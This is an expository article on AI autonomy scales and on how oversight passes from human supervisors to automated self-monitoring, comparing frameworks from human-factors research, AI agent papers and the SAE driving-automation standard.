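# Levels of AI autonomy and the move from human supervision to self-monitoring

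## What autonomy levels describe and who catches the errors

An autonomy level ranks how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides and does without a person, in a stated task and setting. At the lowest level of a typical scale, the system responds when someone calls on it, and a person does everything else. At the highest level, it runs for hours or days while people see little more than a log. The best-known scale ranks driving automation. In recent years, researchers and companies have written similar scales for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent note in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that OpenAI stresses finishing tasks independently in its definition, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own process and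 tools.

People use autonomy levels to decide how closely someone must watch a system. At the lower levels, a person supervises the system and must notice and correct its errors. At the higher levels, people rely on the system to notice its own errors. A mistake that nobody is watching for can do far more harm than the same mistake under supervision, so the move from supervision to self-monitoring needs more care than any other step on the scale.

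### Autonomy, capability and reach

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a choice developers make. To illustrate this, the paper describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The request is also the same, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises what the user finds. At the highest level, the agent produces the whole report, and the user's only control is an emergency off switch.

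Capability is what a system can do, and permission is what it may do alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a signature before doing it. In their scheme, capability sets a ceiling, and the organisation picks a permitted level at or below it based on the possible damage, whether people can undo it, and who would answer for it. A weak system can also get a good deal of freedom if its task is narrow enough.

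A system's reach, meaning what it can read, change, send or spend, is also separate from its autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day with nobody watching and do very little harm. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank reach, which they call "agency", on its own scale, from reasoning over supplied text to making final entries in official records. One of their examples is a highly autonomous agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot alter any official record.

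Safin and Balta also point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to claw back. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a source-control repository, which programmers can roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can undo. An organisation that wants to supervise less can therefore restrict what the system can do, as well as look for a better model. For instance, it can let the agent write only drafts that someone later makes final.

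A model has no autonomy level on its own; a level applies to a model doing a particular task with particular tools in a particular setting. The same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment, with a person approving each step, and write access in another, with nobody approving any. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising and the product's design together. Some of the evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone drove it. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since the user base was growing and changing over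 the same months. Feng and colleagues account for the role of deployment in their proposal for autonomy certificates, which would lapse whenever the agent's tools or setting changed.

### Four jobs

Any supervised process contains four jobs: doing the work, noticing errors, correcting them, and answering for the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition of human oversight on noticing and correcting, which they call monitoring and intervening. They add that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. People can easily have one without the other. For example, an analyst who reads logs may spot a fault but have no way to stop it.

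Suppose a company brings in an agent to edit its software. Until then, a programmer wrote each change, a colleague read it, the programmer fixed what the colleague found, and both heard about it if the product broke. The company can hand each of these jobs to the agent separately.

Companies usually hand the work to AI before they hand over the checking. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's own code. A company could hand over only the writing and still have a human colleague read every line.

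Noticing moves when automatic checks take over the reading. In Wang's account a second agent reviews each change in a fresh context before anyone formally proposes it. Several agents then hunt for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A classifier rates the risk of the change and asks for no human approval, one or two, although some parts of the code always need a person. Other organisations are moving the same way. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. (An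 AI code review vendor sponsored the survey, and the respondents may well lean towards such tools.)

An agent can take over correcting errors even when a person still finds them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent that picks up an issue a reviewer has raised and has already updated the change once by the time the author returns to it. The reverse can also happen, when an automatic test finds a fault and a programmer repairs it.

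Answering for the work is the hardest of the four to hand over. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of rules for contributors to the operating system's core, lets an AI assistant find and demonstrate a bug, then write and test a fix. But only the human submitter may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and that person must review all the AI's code and take full responsibility for the contribution. A company could drop such a rule and accept changes without a person's name on them. Responsibility would then fall on the company, because nobody can discipline or sue the agent. Zheng and colleagues also place responsibility on the company at their highest permitted level.

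A single number for autonomy hides which of these jobs have moved and shows little about how well the machine does them. Wang reports that, from June to September 2026, the number of changes Claude Code's team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. That is a good sign, but a team can reverse a faulty change only after someone or something finds the fault, so the figure would not include faults that both the agents and the people overlooked.

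In a supervised system, people rely on a person to notice and correct errors. In a self-monitoring system, they rely on the system itself to detect its errors and limits and respond safely, through automatic checks that developers have built into or attached to it. The distinction depends on this reliance, since a supervised system may also have dozens of automatic tests and a self-monitoring one may have an employee who reads its logs every week. Having a person sign off on decisions doesn't by itself make a system supervised. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how police in Durham, England, kept the final decision on whether to hold a suspect but frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. The briefing advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting alone when operators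 lean that heavily on its recommendations.

### Forms of human supervision

A "human in the loop" may approve a plan, watch a stream of actions or investigate an accident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that these roles differ in information, delay and workload. Most human oversight takes one of five forms, ordered here from most to least involvement.

When every action needs approval, the agent pauses until a person says yes or no. This check comes before any harm, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that such actions require confirmation prompts or similar means of stepping in. But approving each action takes up reviewers' attention, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already finds signs of strain. It cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain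 actions should go to human reviewers, and Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that deliberately tire reviewers out.

Watching during the work means letting the agent run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Claude Code users adopt this approach more as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval entirely in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of vigilance. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more interruptions. Neither figure measures how many errors users missed.

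In review afterwards, a person checks the finished work. This takes little effort and may be enough for changes that people can reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it is not enough in general, because AI systems make errors in patterns that looking at the output does not reveal. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and the developers described real difficulty in reviewing agents' code. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. When that happens, people are relying on the tests to catch errors, quite possibly without anyone having decided that they should.

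Reviewing only a sample goes further, leaving most actions unread. It helps people estimate how often the system errs, so they can retrain or restrict it, but it catches very few individual errors. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who reads a random 5 percent will see an average of 0.5 harmful actions.

In the last arrangement, a person responds only to escalations, which are cases the system hands over because it is unsure or blocked. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. In one design, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers removed that step, and the expert now sees only items on which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. A document that the agent misroutes with high confidence never reaches the expert, although its recipient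 may notice the error. The system therefore chooses what the supervisor sees and has already taken over most of the job of noticing errors. Somewhat encouragingly, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company acknowledges that this doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

An organisation can mix these forms. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and policy, so the same agent might edit documentation freely but need approval before it uses a payment system.

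### Counting caught and missed errors

To compare a human supervisor with an automatic check, one needs the same measures for both. A checker is anything that judges an action or output, before or after it takes effect. Its catch rate is the share of real errors it stops, its miss rate is the share it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it wrongly stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful:

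| | 10 harmful actions | 990 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Checker stops the action | 8 (catch rate 80%) | 99 (false alarm rate 10%) |
| Checker lets the action through | 2 (miss rate 20%) | 891 |

Harmful actions are rare, so only 8 of the checker's 107 alarms are real, about one in thirteen. Even a considerably better checker would raise mostly false alarms. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, because a checker that stopped nothing would judge 990 of 1,000 actions correctly.

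The catch rate is just as misleading alone, because a checker can reach 100 percent by stopping everything. A test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which separates a checker's skill from its suspicion. Skill, or sensitivity, is

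d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the checker in the table, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Now take a second checker that catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but stops 198 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, which is again 2.12. The second checker is no better at telling harmful from harmless; it just stops more. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a missed error costs compared with a needless stop.

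With only ten harmful actions, a checker may catch them all by luck, and the formula then gives infinity. The standard correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, which turns ten out of ten into about 95 percent. A checker can also be right by accident, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, records whether a model that rejects an error also names the rule it broke.

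### When the system reaches its limits

A system's operating domain is the set of tasks and conditions for which someone has approved it to work at a given level. Its fallback is what happens, and who acts, when it fails or leaves that domain. A safe state is a condition that the system can reach without help and in which waiting does little harm, such as a parked car or a paused task.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will recognise the limits of its domain. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have given it a way to stop or hand over control. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Under supervision, the fallback is a person, who may not react in time. Without a supervisor, the two harmful actions that the checker misses in the table take effect.

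## Choosing a scale of autonomy

Anyone who wants to supervise a system less has to say how much less. Published scales provide terms for this, but they measure different things. Some measure the computer's part in a single decision. Others measure the role left to the user, the authority an organisation grants, or how much of a research project a machine plans for itself. The same system can correctly be placed at different levels on two scales, so "level 4" means very little until the reader knows which scale it comes from.

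### Scales from human factors research

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could control an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance with a computer's help. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for one-off undersea jobs, and the authors expected the quickest gains from giving modest computer aid to a person who kept the higher-level planning. They described ten ways for the person and the computer to share a decision. Later authors reworded the list, and the version that people usually quote runs roughly like this:

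| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
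| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, levels 5 and 6 in how the person consents, and levels 7 to 9 in what the computer tells the person afterwards. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so a supervisor who has fallen asleep stops every action at level 5 and none at level 6. The scale does not cover whether the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, or whether anyone can undo the action.

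Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They gave each function its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Suppose a hospital system reads every chest scan and marks suspicious areas, while a doctor makes the diagnosis and orders the treatment. The system is high on the first two functions and low on the last two, so a single level for the whole system would be misleading.

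The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and his co-authors first consider how a design affects the person's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency, and loss of skill. They then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. They chose this order because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Separating the functions also exposes a weak form of supervision, in which a reviewer approves every action an agent takes but sees only the agent's own summary of what it found, and so has no independent view of the facts.

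### Scales for AI systems

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought autonomy levels to general-purpose AI in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They ranked systems by performance and generality, then added a separate scale for how people use them. It runs from no AI (0) through AI as a tool (1), a consultant (2), a collaborator (3) and an expert (4) to AI as an agent (5), which is fully autonomous. They argued that gains in capability unlock the higher levels without obliging anyone to use them. A teacher might still choose level 0 so that pupils learn. The paper listed autonomous personal assistants as an example of level 5 and marked that level as not yet unlocked, an assessment that quickly became outdated.

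Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role, so the terms they share with the DeepMind scale are easy to confuse. On the DeepMind scale, a "consultant" is an AI that a person consults, at level 2, while on theirs it is a user whom the agent consults, at level 3. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the DeepMind scale and level 2 on theirs.

At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the work with the agent. In the paper's running example, writing a research report, the collaborator edits the agent's plan, does the dataset analysis, and can take over if the agent starts looping or inventing references. A consultant (level 3) may not be able to take over, but can comment, pause the agent and ask it to make changes. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or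 approval for a consequential action. An observer (level 5) can read the logs and shut the agent off.

These roles suit product designers well, because each implies particular controls. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that at level 4, users may approve actions without looking, and the agent may not identify which actions are consequential enough to ask about. They find few good reasons to build level 5 agents. One is work inside a sealed simulation, and another is material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

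Determining an agent's level is harder than describing the levels. Feng and colleagues propose that testers set a passing score and first run the agent alone. If it passes, it is level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This test fits poorly with their definition of autonomy as a design choice, because it measures the least help an agent needs to pass. An agent that passed alone would be level 5 even if its owner made it ask permission before every step.

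Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by numbering capability (C1 to C5) and allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) separately. A C3 system can have at most A3 autonomy.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out single tasks on request | Start each task and correct its errors |
| A2 | Recommend | Give instructions, decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out multi-step work, with approval or with a way to undo or contain it | Supervise |
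| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, sometimes through irreversible actions | Set goals and limits, handle exceptions |
| A5 | Run operations under a policy | Write the policy |

The likely failures differ by level. At A2 they are bad advice, and at A3 unwanted actions. At A4 they come mostly from poor design or specification, because nobody approves individual steps, and at A5 from poor governance. If the risk is unacceptable at the capability ceiling, the organisation considers a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

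Two systems already in use show how this works. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents rates C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system rates C4. Its owners allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3 and may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Both systems have one level less autonomy than their capability rating permits, though Zheng and colleagues don't require this gap.

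Science has scales of its own. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes six levels for machines that do research:

- At level 0, AI is an ordinary computing tool.
- At level 1, it performs one bounded task, such as analysing data.
- At level 2, it links several tasks but needs people to select, transfer or approve things repeatedly.
- At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, within a question and a range of experiments that people have fixed.
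- At level 4, it poses subsidiary questions of its own within a broad field.
- At level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods.

From level 3 upwards, this scale mostly ranks systems by how much of the research agenda they set, not by how closely anyone checks their results. King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk, and notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

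Different scales can place the same research system at different levels. The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives it as an example of level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where AI carries out the work and people verify it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), whose scale also runs from 0 to 4, puts it at level 4 because that scale defines the level by whether the system's results feed into its next step, not by who verifies them. The level given to A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, also depends on the scale. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared research facilities, cites it as a demonstration of level 5, full autonomy. King classes it as a self-driving laboratory, which works within a defined experimental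 domain, and that description matches King's level 3.

### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a company gives its coding agent a list of bugs in the evening. The agent works alone overnight, writing fixes in a separate copy of the code, running the tests and revising whatever fails. In the morning, a programmer must approve each change before the agent can merge it into the main version.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the merge is at level 5, because the computer needs approval to carry out its recommendation. The overnight edits are at level 7 or 8, because the agent makes them first and leaves a record for anyone who looks. The same agent can therefore be at different levels on one scale, depending on which decision is ranked.

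On the scale of user roles, the agent is at level 4. The programmer is an approver who needs to act only when the agent requires sign-off or gets stuck.

The allowed level is less obvious. Zheng and colleagues use advanced coding agents as their example of C4, so the allowed level can be at most A4. The approval before merging and the ease of rolling back a change to a repository both suggest A3. But their nickname for A3 is "eyes on", and nobody was watching the agent at three in the morning, so someone who cared mainly about the unsupervised steps could argue for A4. A3 seems the better fit, since nothing takes effect outside the agent's copy of the code until a person approves it.

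The same agent thus ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user has so little to do, but in the middle of the other two, because the user still controls the most important step.

Now suppose the company drops the approval and lets the agent merge any change that passes the automatic tests:

| Scale | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, applied to the merge | 5 | 7, if the agent always reports the merge |
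| User roles | 4 | Still 4 if the agent can ask for help when stuck; 5 if it cannot |
| Allowed autonomy | A3 | Still A3 if someone supervises and can undo merges; otherwise A4 |

Without the approval step, the tests have to catch errors that the programmer would have caught, yet two of the three scales may assign the same level either way. The A3 in the last column also depends on a generous view of what people can undo. If merged code goes live immediately and deletes customer records, rolling back the code won't restore them.

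A scale for chemistry agents handles this case better. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) bases an agent's level on the outermost feedback loop it can reliably close without a mandatory human gate, which is a human step that ordinary work cannot continue without. The coding agent closes an inner loop of writing, testing and fixing. In the outer loop, changes go live and their effects come back as new bug reports. The merge approval is a gate in that outer loop, and removing it lets the agent close the loop alone. The requirement that the agent do so reliably is useful because a company can remove a gate quickly but needs evidence to show that the agent copes without it.

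### Objections to levels, and replies

The coding agent illustrates the most common complaint about autonomy scales, that one number hides several dimensions. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which systems resemble agents, alongside others such as learning and interaction with the environment. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because on it more automation always means less human control. Many good designs have a lot of automation and a lot of human control. A phone camera sets focus and exposure faster than a photographer could, and the photographer still decides what to shoot and when. This criticism seems right about whole products, but it is weaker for a single decision, because the merge either waits for approval or doesn't.

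One remedy is to score more dimensions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and how far harm could spread, and takes the user-role level as a further input. It puts an agent in the high-risk tier if any dimension scores 3, because an average would hide serious risks. For example, eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 average only about 1.17.

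Full autonomy alone is also enough to put an agent in the high-risk tier. Even an agent that could only run a calculator would land in the same tier as one that moves money between banks, if users had no means to step in. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious rule, and a needless review of a calculator takes little effort. But the tier is a poor guide to which of these two agents needs watching.

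Extra dimensions also make a scale slower to use and harder to apply consistently. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels because lawyers and risk officers, not just engineers, have to apply them, and people tend to apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. King's approach of keeping the single autonomy level but always reporting it with the other facts looks like a reasonable compromise.

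Critics also object that levels imply that the highest one is the goal. Numbering them does seem to encourage this view. *Autonomous Research Agents* specially marks systems whose authors claimed a level without any outside check, which suggests that some researchers treat a high level as an achievement. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* describes level 5 as an aspiration for laboratories run by their owners, but recommends levels 3 and 4 for shared national facilities. It considers level 5 an unacceptable risk there because failures are expensive and users' experiments vary so much.

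Most researchers who have recently proposed scales reject outright the idea that a higher level is better. Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and that capable models are useful at every level. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3, and their scheme lets an organisation lower a system's level without reassessing its capability. These are good replies, but a 5 will still look better than a 4 to someone who only glances at the scale on a slide.

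A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed department-funded studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they did little for designers and were even counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The task force also objected to the assumption that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. A drone might need close control while landing and hardly any while crossing open sea. Instead of levels, the board wanted designers to state which functions the person and the computer each perform, and to let that division change between phases of a mission.

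Part of this criticism applies less to the newer scales, because Feng and colleagues build theirs around the user, and Zheng and colleagues assess a system together with the organisation around it. The point about phases still holds, though. The overnight coding agent has one level while it edits and another when it merges, so an organisation that records only one is missing information it needs.

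There is also an empirical problem with levels of automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber of North Carolina State University examined the assumptions behind types and levels of automation in the opening paper of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that these models may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that researchers should move from artificial settings to the problems of real ones. A level describes the role a designer gave the supervisor, so researchers still need to measure how well the supervisor performs it.

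Two adjacent levels can also differ mostly in name. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks to approve. It poses much the same risk as an agent that needs no click.

The most radical objection is that autonomy does not come in degrees. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the belief that it does the "levels of autonomy" fallacy and find it in the EU AI Act and in guidance from the US standards institute NIST, among others. They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent when developers put the model inside a loop. A program prompts the model, reads its output as a function call, executes the call on an outside system, and feeds the result back, repeating until a stopping condition is met. An older, smaller model inside such a loop can change a live database, while even an advanced model outside one can only produce text. In their view, placing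 both on one spectrum according to how much a person is present misses this engineering difference.

Osmond and Jego therefore conclude that regulators should examine things they can audit, such as which functions the program may call, which systems it can reach, and how well the developer has isolated it. They also warn that a law covering only "level 4 or 5" agents would exempt level 3 systems that already have tools and a loop.

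Osmond and Jego are right that the loop is a difference in kind, and it is a good test of whether something is an agent. It does not help much in comparing agents that already have one, since the overnight coding agent runs the same loop whether or not a programmer approves its merges. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a call. But a developer can require confirmation for every call, for a few dangerous ones or for none, so autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. Their warning about level 3 also presupposes that the scale means something, because it concerns where on the scale to put the threshold.

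### Matching the scale to the decision

As the two versions of the coding agent suggest, an organisation choosing a scale should write down its decision as a change from one arrangement to another, then place both arrangements on the scale. If both get the same level, the scale cannot inform the decision, however widely people use it.

The choice of scale depends on the decision to be made. A team deciding which controls to give its users should use the scale of user roles, because it places a user who can take over at a different level from one who can only comment. A risk committee deciding what to authorise needs the scale of allowed levels, with the capability levels as an upper limit. Engineers deciding which part of a task to automate will do better with the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. A laboratory deciding whether a machine may choose its own questions can use King's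 scale, which makes that distinction. For approving one kind of action, Sheridan and Verplank's list, now nearly fifty years old, is still among the best options because it separates waiting for consent from going ahead without it.

Some decisions need two scales, while others can be made without one. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether an agent can reach a payment system doesn't need a scale and should inspect the agent's permissions. An organisation that does use a level should record the scale's name, the task and the setting beside the number so that a colleague can check it, as in "user role 4, for merging fixes to the billing code, with a programmer's approval".

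A company that hands supervision to the system itself relies on the system, rather than a person, to notice errors. None of the scales above separates its levels mainly by who must notice errors, although the driving scale, SAE J3016, comes close by specifying who must watch the road.

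## Finding the point where monitoring passes to the machine

Driving has the most exact definition of the point at which a machine takes over noticing errors. It appears in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly called J3016. The April 2021 edition is still current, though DIN, the German standards institute, lists a revision of the standard's international counterpart that began in August 2023.

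### The six levels of driving automation

SAE divides driving into controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, and providing the fallback when something fails. It excludes trip planning. Each level assigns these jobs to a person or to the system, and every level except the lowest and highest also has a limited operating domain.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback | Domain |
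|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0, the driver does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it steps in only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2, it does both but recognises only some hazards, so the driver must watch the road and the system the whole time.

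A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat can read emails but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. Examples are a driverless taxi in a mapped city centre and a car that parks itself after its owner has walked away. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a typically skilled person could, although it might still pull over and wait for a snowstorm to pass.

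These levels apply to features, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. Feng and colleagues would find an agent's level by testing it, but SAE International considers it impossible to write a set of tests that would determine a car's level. The level therefore identifies only whom the manufacturer relies on to notice errors. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still officially the person ready to take over.

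### Two separate handovers

The machine takes over monitoring the road between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the road, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive, which means being able to turn their attention to an alert when it comes. SAE distinguishes this from monitoring. For example, people can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it.

At Level 3, however, the machine takes over only part of the monitoring. The system monitors the road and its own driving, but the user must still notice obvious faults in the rest of the car. If a tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull to one side and take over, even if the system has not asked them to. At Level 4, the machine must detect such faults too. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that makes a car drift left. The driver notices and corrects the drift at Level 2, but a Level 4 system must do both itself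 and continue in a restricted mode until it reaches a safe state.

The fallback passes to the machine between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system may be able to pull onto a clear hard shoulder without help, but it may have nowhere to go on a bridge without one. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, told SAE International in an interview that such a system remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee that it will always reach a safe state. A Level 4 system must be able to do so whenever necessary. It may invite a passenger to take over when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, it has to stop the car safely.

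SAE calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition", a fair term because some risk usually remains. Depending on the failure, a Level 4 car might leave the traffic lanes or stop where it is. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the user ignores a request to take over, but SAE treats that as a separate emergency measure because it happens after automated driving has ended.

Wendling illustrates the difference with a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. To pass it, the car must cross a double yellow line into the opposite lane, so it contacts a control room. If an operator there steers it past with a joystick, the car is Level 3, because a person has taken over the driving. If the operator instead sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, it is Level 4. A programmer who answers a coding agent's question is much like the operator sending instructions, while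 a programmer who finishes the work by hand is closer to the operator with the joystick.

### What the machine must be able to do

Once nobody is monitoring the machine, it has to detect its own faults. In an example from SAE, a Level 3 car whose radar fails slows down, prompts the user to take over, and keeps driving for several seconds while the user gets ready. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state without relying on a user, so it may need a spare computer or a second power supply.

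Broken parts are probably easier to detect than errors that occur while every part is working. In SAE's definition, watching the road includes noticing undiagnosed errors in the automation. The driver of a Level 2 car does this by braking when the car heads for a truck that its cameras have missed. From Level 3 upwards, the machine has to catch that error itself. A self-test would find the cameras working normally, so the car needs independent evidence, such as a radar signal that conflicts with the picture.

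The machine must also detect when it is leaving its domain. Some limits are easier to check than others. China Daily describes an electric saloon from the Chinese carmaker Changan that may drive itself only in a single lane, in traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h and on certain roads in Chongqing. The car can read its speed and position directly, but it has to judge whether the traffic around it counts as a jam. Conditions can also change briefly. SAE's example is a Level 3 car that needs visible lane markings and comes to a stretch where they have faded. It can manage for a short time by using a map or following the car ahead, but if the markings don't reappear soon, it must ask the user to take over. A system that is too strict will interrupt the user constantly, while one that is too tolerant will drive on without information it needs.

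Finally, the machine has to act in time. Wendling argues that a car can't hand control to a person in the middle of an emergency, and notes that German law already reflects this. A Level 3 system must therefore deal with a sudden obstacle itself and ask the person to take over only when there is time for a handover.

### Why Level 3 is awkward

Level 3 allows people to stop watching the road but requires them to drive again within seconds of a request. Drivers differ in how long they need to take over safely, so a request that gives one person enough time may come too late for another. Level 3 is also hard to build, because the car must handle every emergency while it waits for its driver. A car that can do this already has much of what Level 4 requires, but its driver must still stay awake to take over.

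Carmakers in Europe and the United States retreated from Level 3 in 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop Personal Pilot when it updated the 7 Series in April. The €6,000 option worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz shelved Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h. According to S&P Global (2026), Stellantis had shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, and BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand for Level 3 was too weak to make it profitable.

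The new 7 Series was due to get a Level 2 system instead. In BMW's iX3, the same kind of system costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they keep watching the road. Buyers pay about a quarter as much for a system that works at more than twice the speed. This is possible partly because BMW can rely on the driver to catch what the system misses.

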